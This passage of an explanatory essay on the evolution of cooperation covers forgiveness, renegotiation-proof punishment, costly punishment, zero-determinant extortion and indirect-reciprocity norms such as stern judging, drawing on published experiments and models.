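If win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting because that earned it 3 points. This can protect cooperation in a population by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading. Among cooperative players, always cooperate does at least as well as tit-for-tat, so it can become more common by chance until defectors have many players to exploit. In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007) identify this drift as one of tit-for-tat's two weaknesses, along with its inability to correct mistakes. They modelled evolution in finite populations containing always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Selection favoured win-stay, lose-shift when the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value, and always defect when it was below. It never favoured tit-for-tat, although the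 presence of tit-for-tat lowered the benefit that win-stay, lose-shift needed. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) had already reported in *Nature* that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in simulations with a wider range of strategies.

It needs this kind of help because it does badly against persistent defectors. It cooperates with them every second round, losing an average of half a point a round in the example for as long as the game lasts.

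### Why unforgiving strategies are fragile

Grim trigger does not have this weakness, but two grim trigger players lose all future cooperation after a single slip. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) studied which strategies could persist in a population whatever new strategies entered it. They used replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

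A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which it takes over. Dal Bó and Pujals call the basin uniformly large if the strategy can repel every invasion up to some fixed size, say 5 per cent of the population, whatever mix of strategies the invaders use, for all sufficiently patient players and sufficiently rare errors. They call a strategy unforgiving if, after even one possible history, it defects for ever whatever the partner does. They prove that no unforgiving strategy has a uniformly large basin, which rules out both grim trigger and always defect.

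The proof for grim trigger uses a newcomer that plays like grim trigger with one exception. If both players defect in the first round, which happens only if both slip, the newcomer overlooks it and plays grim trigger from then on. In the running example, ignoring any later errors, the calculation after the double slip is the same as when Ruth did not know her new neighbour's strategy. Forgiving gains 17 points against another newcomer, who also forgives, and loses 1 against a grim trigger player, so it earns more on average once newcomers make up more than 1/18 of the population. At δ = 0.99 this threshold is only 1/198, and it falls towards zero as players become more patient.

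A double slip is very unlikely, but this does not help grim trigger, because the low probability scales down the newcomer's gains and losses equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. An unforgiving strategy's harshness is a disadvantage even when it would take effect only after a rare accident.

Dal Bó and Pujals also considered strategies that always prescribe the same move to both players, as grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift do after the first round. In the limit of very patient players and much rarer errors, such a strategy can have a uniformly large basin only if it returns to full cooperation after every history. They prove that win-stay, lose-shift has one under certain conditions. The theorem favours forgiveness but not leniency, since win-stay, lose-shift punishes the first defection. An unforgiving strategy may still survive in a shorter game with more mistakes, or when there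 are fewer kinds of newcomer.

### Where forgiveness fails

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) models a game in which players take turns to move instead of choosing at the same time. Neither win-stay, lose-shift nor tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes in this version, but a strategy called Forgiver does. It defects once after a defection and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time.

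The researchers had 26 simple strategies play one another in games of 100 rounds, with errors in 5% of moves. They ran replicator dynamics from 10,000 random mixtures of the strategies. The table shows where the populations ended for a cost of 1.

| Benefit b | Mixture led by Forgiver | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
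| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

At b = 3, two Forgivers earn about 175 points each over the game, compared with 105 for two tit-for-tat players and 28 for two grim trigger players. A player who always defects earns 148 points against a Forgiver, which is less than Forgivers earn from one another, so a few defectors cannot spread among them. A few Forgivers cannot spread among defectors either, even though everyone would gain from cooperation. Each Forgiver loses 36 points in a typical game, while the defectors earn 10 from each other, and only because of mistakes.

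Forgiveness also fails when cooperation is worth too little. Forgiver cooperates with a persistent defector every second round, which gives the defector about b/2 per round, while two Forgivers would get about b − c if they made no mistakes. The cooperators earn more only if b is greater than 2c, and errors raise the bar. In an infinitely long game, Zagorsky and colleagues find, always defect cannot invade a population of Forgivers if

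b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The right-hand side is about 2.3 with one error in twenty moves and 3.6 with one in five.

Forgiver is not an equilibrium by itself. At b = 3, an unconditional cooperator earns slightly more against Forgivers than Forgivers earn against each other, so the populations where Forgiver was most common also contained some tit-for-tat and several strategies that end up cooperating unconditionally. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives a more general analysis that helps to explain why no single fixed rule won. When players take turns, make mistakes and remember only one round, they can sustain stable cooperation only by randomising. After mutual defection, they must cooperate with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

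Grim trigger remained stable in Zagorsky and colleagues' model even when they added mutation. This does not contradict Dal Bó and Pujals's theorem, because the model's 26 strategies did not include the newcomer that defeats grim trigger in the theorem's proof, and neither patience nor accuracy was close to its limit.

### How people forgive when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested forgiveness on 384 people at a Harvard laboratory, who played repeated donation games for money, each against someone new. The chance of another round was 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. The ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5,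 2, 2.5 or 4. Two other treatments kept the ratio at 4 and lowered the error rate to 1/16 or zero.

At a ratio of 1.5, always defect was the only equilibrium. Tit-for-tat could not deter defection at that ratio because, under the error-adjusted condition for generosity, a player who saved 1 point by defecting would lose only 0.98 points later, even if the partner never intended to forgive. Cooperative equilibria existed at the higher ratios.

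The researchers counted a player as lenient if she and her partner had both been cooperating and she kept cooperating after her partner's first defection. They counted her as forgiving if she defected in response to a defection and then returned to cooperation. The table gives the results for the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
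|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The leniency figure for the lowest ratio is uncertain, because the paper also gives it as 17 per cent. Either way, people were far less lenient where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Forgiveness rose only at a ratio of 2.5, which may explain why overall cooperation was higher there than at 2, even though players began equally cooperative at both ratios.

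The last three rows show the effect of errors. People were more lenient and more forgiving when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was accidental. The increase in leniency was clear at an error rate of 1/16 but only marginally significant at 1/8. Leniency was, if anything, higher at the lower error rate, which surprised the researchers because a defection is better evidence of bad intent when errors are rarer. Cooperation fell noticeably at an error rate of 1/8 but not at 1/16.

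At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, players in this experiment could forgive at most about 24 per cent of defections at random before their partners would do best by always defecting. The observed rate of leniency was 63 per cent, but most players seem to have kept count of defections instead of forgiving each one at that rate. The researchers estimated which of 20 strategies best fitted the moves that players intended, and found that lenient strategies accounted for 60 to 63 per cent of play at the three higher ratios. Common ones were tit-for-two-tats, a version of it that punishes twice, and versions of grim trigger that defect permanently only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. A further check suggested that most of the leniency came from longer memory and not from random forgiveness.

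Simple strategies were much more common without errors. When the researchers applied the same method to earlier error-free experiments and their own, strategies with at most one round of memory accounted for 76 per cent of play without errors and 33 per cent with them. With errors at 1/8, they found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift at any ratio, although it was an equilibrium at a ratio of 4.

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how well each strategy would have done against the estimated mix of players. The table shows the expected payoffs for eight of these strategies at an error rate of 1/8.

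| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-two-tats, punishing twice | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
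| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

Always defect earned most at the lowest ratio. At the higher ratios, the highest-earning strategy that people used was always a lenient one: grim trigger after two bad rounds at 2, the twice-punishing version of tit-for-two-tats at 2.5, and ordinary tit-for-two-tats at 4. At a ratio of 4, always defect earned 29 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats, while tit-for-tat earned only about 2 per cent less. In games of eight rounds, alternating retaliation had little time to reduce earnings, and a lenient partner would often end it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against never forgiving when cooperation is valuable, but weak evidence that leniency beats prompt retaliation followed by forgiveness.

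The leniency could also be exploited. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers tit-for-two-tats, except through errors. At the three higher ratios, opening with a defection and then playing a lenient strategy would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. The researchers found nobody doing this, perhaps because the gain was only 0.2 per cent at a ratio of 4 and 0.9 per cent at 2.5, though it was about 5 per cent at 2.

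Many people kept defecting even where it earned them little. The strategy of always defecting still had an estimated share of 23 per cent at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. Some players had defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds, so they had little chance to learn what cooperation would earn them. Kindness does not seem to explain why other players were lenient. Those who gave more money away in a dictator game afterwards were no more lenient than others, and Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency was mainly strategic.

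Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economics studies, including this experiment, for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*. Anna Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replications. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of the 18, and the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network for open research, lists this experiment among the successes. The replication tested only one effect, so it supports the experiment's general reliability more than its estimates of which strategies people used and what each one earned.

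## Why harsher retaliation is not always better

### When both players want to skip the punishment

Grim trigger is subgame perfect, since neither player gains by cooperating alone after a defection. But both would gain by cooperating again together, because each could then expect 20 points instead of 0. Ruth's neighbour could suggest that they forget his defection and resume cooperating, and if Ruth agreed, she would gain as much as he would.

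If a player expects to be able to negotiate a fresh start after defecting, the threat of punishment no longer deters him. He can defect, save a point, propose a fresh start and later do the same again. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) therefore doubt that players would carry out any punishment that hurts them both. If the two believed at the start that they could cooperate, one defection gives them no reason to stop believing it.

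Farrell and Maskin call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a point at which both players would do better by switching to what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. This test excludes punishments that the players would agree to drop. Grim trigger fails it, and so does win-stay, lose-shift, although each player loses only 2 points in its single round of mutual defection. But an equilibrium can pass the test without being a good one. Permanent defection passes because it prescribes the same moves after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to.

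### One round of penance

A victim who benefits from a punishment will not agree to drop it. Suppose the neighbour must make up for defecting by cooperating for one round while Ruth defects, after which both cooperate again. If he defects in that round too, he must make up for it in the next round instead.

Ruth earns b in the penance round, which is c more than the b − c she would have earned if they had resumed cooperation without it. In the example she can expect 21 points instead of 20, so she has no reason to accept a proposal to skip the penance.

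The neighbour can expect

−c + δ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

from accepting the penance, which is 17 points. If he refuses for one round, he earns 0 now and faces the same penance a round later, which is worth δ times as much, or 15.3 points. He therefore accepts as long as the total is not negative. Multiplying it by 1 − δ gives the condition −c(1 − δ) + δ(b − c) ≥ 0, which simplifies to δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

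The same condition deters him from defecting in the first place, because defecting would save him c now and lose him b in the next round, just as it would against tit-for-tat. One round of penance can therefore deter players as impatient as those grim trigger can deter, whereas one round of mutual defection deters only more patient players.

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation, contrary to what Farrell had claimed in notes circulated in 1983 and 1984. Players who are patient enough can sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows, using punishments that the punisher always benefits from carrying out. Farrell and Maskin agreed in a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and added that cooperation requires no more patience than it does without renegotiation.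 Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistaken step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions. The calculation for Ruth and her neighbour does not depend on that step.

Renegotiation is a greater obstacle in some other games. Suppose two firms sell the same product and buyers go to the cheaper one. A punishment that rewards the victim must let it make a profit while the offender makes little, but the offender can undercut any fixed price the victim charges. The victim must therefore vary its price at random, which wastes some of the profit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that patient firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32 per cent of it. If the firms could not renegotiate, almost any division would be possible.

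### Contrite tit-for-tat

When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round while the offender cooperates, but then the offender retaliates against the retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by distinguishing justified defections from unjustified ones. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) traces the strategy to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden and cites later work by Boyd and by Wu and Axelrod.

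Each player is in either good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player who defects stays in good standing only if she was provoked, meaning she was in good standing and her partner was not. Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless provoked. The table shows what two players using this strategy do after each kind of error in round 2, with Ruth's move listed first.

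| Round | The neighbour defects by mistake | Ruth misreads his cooperation as defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C, D | C, C |
| 3 | D, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, C | C, D |
| 5 | C, C | D, C |

After the slip, both players know that the neighbour defected without provocation. He accepts Ruth's defection in round 3 and regains his good standing by cooperating, which ends the retaliation.

After the misreading, he thinks they are both in good standing, so Ruth's defection in round 3 looks unprovoked to him and he defects in round 4. Ruth believes her defection was justified and that his cooperation had settled the matter, so she sees his defection as a new offence. The two then alternate defections, just as tit-for-tat players do.

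According to Boerlijst and colleagues, contrite tit-for-tat invades a population of defectors just as well as tit-for-tat does. It therefore needs no help from harsher strategies, unlike generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The researchers also propose Prudent Pavlov, which uses a simpler rule for standing and recovers from both kinds of error.

### Paying to harm a partner

A player may be able to pay to make a partner worse off, instead of just withholding help. Economists call this costly punishment. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 104 students played repeated games, and some of them had this option. They played in anonymous pairs, with a 0.75 chance of another round after each one, and changed partners after each game. The table shows what each move did.

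| Move | Effect on the player | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 or +3 |
| Defect | +1 | −1 |
| Punish | −1 | −4 |

Defecting took a point from the partner, so it was harsher than defecting in the donation game. Punishing left a player 2 points worse off than defecting did and took 3 more points from the partner. Control groups could only cooperate or defect.

| Benefit of cooperation | Cooperation without punishment option | Cooperation with the option | Moves that were punishments |
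|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish raised cooperation but made no significant difference to average payoffs, because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from extra cooperation. With a benefit of 2, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total and each punishment destroys 5. In 100 moves, cooperation created about 52 points and punishment destroyed 38, which left 14, compared with 21 in the control group. With a benefit of 3, the net totals were about 90 with punishment and 86 in the control group.

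Individuals who punished more often earned less. The five highest earners in the version with a benefit of 2 never punished. Players who were more likely to punish immediately after a partner's defection also earned less, so bad luck in meeting defectors does not seem to explain the pattern. The highest earners usually answered defection with defection, much like tit-for-tat. The experimenters did not decide who would punish, so this is a correlation, and the average payoffs are firmer evidence.

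*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that the experiment made punishment an alternative to cooperation, whereas most studies let people punish after they have chosen whether to cooperate. It also argues that pairs do not need costly punishment because they can readily reach full cooperation with strategies such as tit-for-tat. However, the control groups were far from full cooperation, so punishment could have helped considerably. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) found that, in another repeated two-player game, defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked defection and retaliation.

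### Punishment in groups

Withholding cooperation in a group hurts other cooperators as well as the free rider. In a common version of the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 units, and every unit contributed gives each player 0.4 units. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each unit, while the other three gain 1.2 in total. If she stops contributing because one member gives nothing, she also hurts the two who gave. Costly punishment lets her target only the free rider.

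In an influential experiment published in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce the income of particular group members after seeing what everyone had contributed. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that in Fehr and Gächter's groups that changed every round, average contributions were 3.7 units without punishment and 11.5 with it. Many people paid to punish even though they would soon be in a different group and could expect little return.

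Higher contributions did not always make groups richer, because the groups also bore the cost of punishment. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that earlier experiments had been too short, and in 2008 they published one in which fixed groups played for 50 rounds. Punishment raised both contributions and earnings. They concluded, as quoted in Reason, that the costs of punishment "become negligible" in the long run. Once people expect to be punished for free riding, they contribute, so others rarely have to punish them.

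This reasoning favours severe threats only if people can tell who deserves punishment. In long public goods experiments, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that contributions and average earnings both rose with the severity of the available punishment when players could see accurately what others had done. When players could not see this accurately, a standard punishment option reduced earnings even in the long run. A very severe option left earnings about the same as no punishment, because the gains from greater cooperation only covered the cost of punishing.

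### When the punished strike back

Fehr and Gächter's players could not respond to a punishment in the same round. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could pay to harm those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

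According to the earlier version of the study, when groups changed every round, people gave an average of 1.8 units in the last of ten rounds without punishment and 3.1 when those punished could strike back. In a separate session where people could punish but not strike back, they gave 9.25. That session had few participants, but Nikiforakis notes that its average contribution over all ten rounds was close to that in a comparable session run by Fehr and Gächter.

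*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the long-run gains from punishment survive when people can take revenge. The 120 students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. Some groups had no punishment, and some had one anonymous opportunity to punish in each round. In the rest, members had lasting identification numbers and could keep punishing one another within a round until they stopped or ran out of money. Each member would earn 20 units a round if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed fully.

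| Condition | Average contribution, all rounds | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.17 | 22.67 |
| One anonymous opportunity | 13.54 | 27.69 |
| Open-ended punishment | 12.63 | 24.34 |

The anonymous version reproduced the long-run gain in earnings. With open-ended punishment, contributions were almost as high, but spending on punishment did not fall over time because some people carried on feuds. Earnings were not significantly higher than without punishment, but they were not significantly lower than in the anonymous version either. The experiment, which had only ten groups in each condition, therefore can't show that revenge eliminated the gain.

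Counter-retaliation can evidently do harm in two ways. In Nikiforakis's experiment, it deterred people from punishing free riders. In the longer experiment, people kept punishing, but the feuds used up much of the group's gains from cooperation.

Harsher punishment can also do more harm to cooperators, because people sometimes punish them as well as free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reported that punishment of cooperators was widespread in public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants from around the world.

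### Extortion

A player can also use retaliation to claim more than an equal share. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced zero-determinant strategies, which fix a relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. Extortionate versions give their user a larger share of whatever the players earn above the payoff from mutual defection.

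Suppose Ruth's neighbour wants to earn three times as much as she does in a very long game without discounting. He can do so with the strategy below, which depends only on the previous round. The last column compares his chance of cooperating next with his last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Previous round | His payoff minus three times Ruth's | His chance of cooperating next | Change |
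|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Only Ruth defected | −1 − 9 = −10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only he defected | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is one twentieth of the payoff difference in the second column. Over a long game, the changes must average zero because his rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The payoff difference must then average zero too, so he earns exactly three times what Ruth earns, whatever strategy she uses. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, found that zero-determinant strategies exist even when players sometimes misread each other's moves.

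If Ruth always cooperates, the neighbour cooperates in 60 per cent of rounds, and he averages 2.4 points a round to her 0.8. If she always defects, both end up with 0. She can raise her payoff only by raising his three times as much, so if she keeps adjusting her play towards whatever earns her more, she is likely to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but in their simulations the adapting partner reached full cooperation every time. The neighbour then earns more than the 2 points a round he would get from mutual cooperation.

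If he demands too much, Ruth has almost no reason to cooperate. As the ratio rises, his payoff against a full cooperator approaches 2.67 points and hers approaches zero. She may also refuse a smaller demand in the hope that he will lower it. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense for Ruth only if he is watching her response and can change his strategy.

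### How extortion fails

If both players use this extortion strategy, both earn 0, because that is the only way each can earn three times as much as the other. An extortioner also earns 0 against tit-for-tat in a long game, because tit-for-tat always leaves the two players with equal average payoffs.

This makes extortion unstable in an evolving population. In a population of extortioners, a lone unconditional cooperator earns 0.8 points a round while the extortioners earn nothing from one another, so cooperators spread. Extortioners can persist among unconditional cooperators, but in this example they do better than the cooperators only while they make up less than a third of the population. Among tit-for-tat players, a lone extortioner earns 0 points a round while the tit-for-tat players earn 2. Extortion succeeds in theory only under special conditions, such as when extortioners stick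 to their strategy or change it more slowly than their partners do (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*).

Hilbe and colleagues also tested extortion on 60 students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one was designed to gain three times as much as the student, measured from the payoff for mutual defection. The other two were generous, which meant they gave the student an incentive to cooperate but their expected payoff was never higher than the student's. Students could earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating.

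The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but they averaged only about €0.20 a round, compared with €0.24 for the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortionate programs and 68 per cent with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous ones. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

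The researchers suggest that students resisted out of concern for fairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. But ordinary reciprocity could also explain much of the pattern, because students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected, and the extortionate programs defected more.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports the opposite result from longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned how it behaved, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more, and over half of them ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. These people had more time to discover that cooperating increased their own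 earnings, and less reason to hope that refusing to cooperate would make their opponent relent.

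## How reputation repays help through third parties

### Image scoring

People can retaliate only against partners they meet again. When they rarely meet twice, the reward for helping has to come from a stranger who knows what the helper did. In Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring model, observers score a donor on whether she helped or refused, regardless of whom. Donors look only at the recipient's score, and each has a threshold, the lowest score she will accept. Scores in the simulations ran from −5 to +5, so a donor with a threshold of −5 helped everyone and one with a threshold of +6 helped no one.

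This can sustain cooperation only if donors are likely enough to know a recipient's reputation. Nowak gives a simple derivation. Suppose each player acts once as donor and once as recipient, and cooperators help unless they know that the recipient is a defector. They know a recipient's reputation with probability q. Among cooperators, a player who cooperates pays c and receives b, a total of b − c. A defector pays nothing, but only donors who don't know his reputation help him, so he can expect (1 − q)b. Cooperating pays more when

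b − c > (1 − q)b,

which simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. If donors know the reputation nine times in ten, a cooperator earns 2 points and a defector 0.3. If they know it only one time in five, the defector earns 2.4.

The condition for direct reciprocity has the same form, with δ, the chance of meeting again, in place of q, the chance of knowing a reputation. The two cases also match when the population already contains defectors. At q = 0.4, cooperators earn more than defectors only if they make up over 75 per cent of the population. At q = 0.9, they need to make up just over 1/18 of it.

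Nowak and Sigmund's own version has many rounds, in which each player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Everyone starts with a good score, so a defector keeps his until his first turn as donor. Because of this, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With an average of ten rounds, q must be above about 0.41 instead of one third.

Reputations are harder to know in large groups. In one set of simulations, the benefit of helping was ten times the cost, and about ten players saw each decision. Cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

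Caring about one's own reputation is not enough to sustain cooperation. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated donors who looked only at their own score, players cooperated less than 0.1 per cent of the time, because a good score brings no help if donors ignore it. Donors who considered both their own score and the recipient's cooperated in 55 to 80 per cent of interactions. In one version, players could stop helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy was to stop at a score of 1 when everyone saw every decision, and at 4 when only some people did.

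### The cost of refusing a defector

Suppose Carl has refused to help somebody and everyone knows it. Ruth now has a chance to help Carl, and afterwards Daniel will have a chance to help Ruth. Daniel uses image scoring and looks only at Ruth's last decision. If she refuses Carl, Daniel refuses her and she ends with 0 points. If she helps Carl, she loses 1 point, gains 3 from Daniel's help and ends with 2. Ruth therefore does better by helping a known defector.

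More generally, suppose Daniel learns of Ruth's decision with probability q and helps her if he has heard nothing. Helping Carl costs her c and raises her expected return by qb, so she should help him whenever q > c/b. Image scoring needs the same condition to deter defection. If people know enough about one another for reputation to matter, a self-interested donor won't damage her own reputation by refusing to help a defector. Patient tit-for-tat players are similarly reluctant to retaliate against each other.

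Nowak's derivation avoids the problem by assuming that cooperators keep helping one another even after refusing defectors. Nowak and Sigmund did notice that discriminators, who help only recipients with good scores, lower their own scores when they refuse low scorers. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, asked why image scoring had done best in simulations although it was not in an individual's interest to use it. The simulations had used a small, isolated group, where chance strongly influences which strategies spread.

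Even in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation did not last once new strategies could appear at random. Discriminators displaced defectors, but then unconditional cooperators spread by chance among the discriminators, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and defectors returned. In their simplified model, defectors can invade once discriminators fall below about 41 per cent of the population, given the running example's payoffs, an average of ten rounds and full knowledge of reputations.

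Mistakes make image scoring even less stable. Suppose everyone discriminates and knows everyone's last decision, but one intended act of help in a hundred fails. A donor ends a round with a good score only if she meets a recipient with a good score and her help succeeds. So if g is the share of players with good scores, the share in the next round is 0.99g. It halves after about 69 rounds and eventually falls to zero, because each person who refuses a low scorer gets a low score too. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) shows that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur.

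Donors can avoid the dilemma if they can choose whom to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated image scoring in groups of 100 with a benefit only twice the cost. When the program paired donors and recipients at random, donors cooperated 52 per cent of the time, in cycles like Nowak and Sigmund's. When donors could look for a recipient with a good score, they cooperated 96 per cent of the time. Ruth could then pass over Carl and help someone else without damaging her own score. This requires a suitable alternative recipient, and in groups of four cooperation fell to 71 per cent. Partner choice also doesn't help a donor who meets only one person in need and must decide whether to help him.

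### Justified defection

Ruth could damage her own reputation by refusing to help Carl, even if he has a bad one. Observers can prevent this by treating a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation as justified. Contrite tit-for-tat applies this principle, which Sugden called standing, to two players, but it also works across a whole community.

Observers can judge Ruth this way only if they know Carl's reputation as well as what she did. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* compares four common norms. Under all four, a donor gets a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad reputation for refusing to help one. The norms differ only when the recipient is bad. The table shows the reputation a donor receives under each.

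| Donor's decision | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Simple standing is a slightly more lenient version of standing. According to *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016), the two differ in how they judge donors who refuse to help a bad recipient, and in part of the rule for when to help. Under the stricter version, the refusal is justified only if the donor was in good standing herself.

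The next table shows Ruth's total after she decides whether to help Carl and Daniel decides whether to help her. Daniel helps her if her reputation is good.

| Norm | Ruth helps Carl | Ruth refuses Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 2 | 3 |
| Stern judging | −1 | 3 |
| Shunning | −1 | 0 |

Under simple standing and stern judging, discriminating is in Ruth's interest because she gains by refusing Carl. Under shunning, she would also refuse him, but she would lose her good reputation just for meeting him. Bad reputations would then spread as they do under image scoring.

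The same calculation shows that the two successful norms sustain cooperation despite mistakes. Under these norms, a donor loses her good reputation only if she meets a good recipient and her help fails, so if g is the share of good players this round, next round's share is 1 − 0.01g. The share settles at about 99 per cent, and donors help about 98 per cent of the time, whereas under image scoring cooperation dies out.

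Both norms also put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage to discriminators, which image scoring does not. When people make mistakes, there are always a few bad recipients. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators lower their own payoff by helping these recipients, whom they could have refused without harming their reputation. Under stern judging, helping them also damages the helper's reputation.

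Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled norms evolving by natural selection and mutation, with selection acting at more than one level. Stern judging emerged as the robust norm. They attribute its success partly to its lack of ambiguity. In every case, exactly one decision earns a donor a good reputation, and a donor who has lost hers can regain it at once by making that decision.

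### The leading eight

A norm can also take the donor's own reputation into account. Observers then have eight situations to judge, because the donor can be good or bad, the recipient can be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse. They can approve or disapprove in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for judging. Donors also need a rule for when to help, with 16 possibilities. Ohtsuki and Iwasa followed their 2004 analysis with *The leading eight* (2006), which identified eight norms that maintain cooperation.

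According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, these norms bring cooperation close to 100 per cent as errors become rare. If errors are rare but do occur, anyone who alone departs from the norm earns strictly less. The table lists what the eight norms have in common.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
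|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Either | Good |
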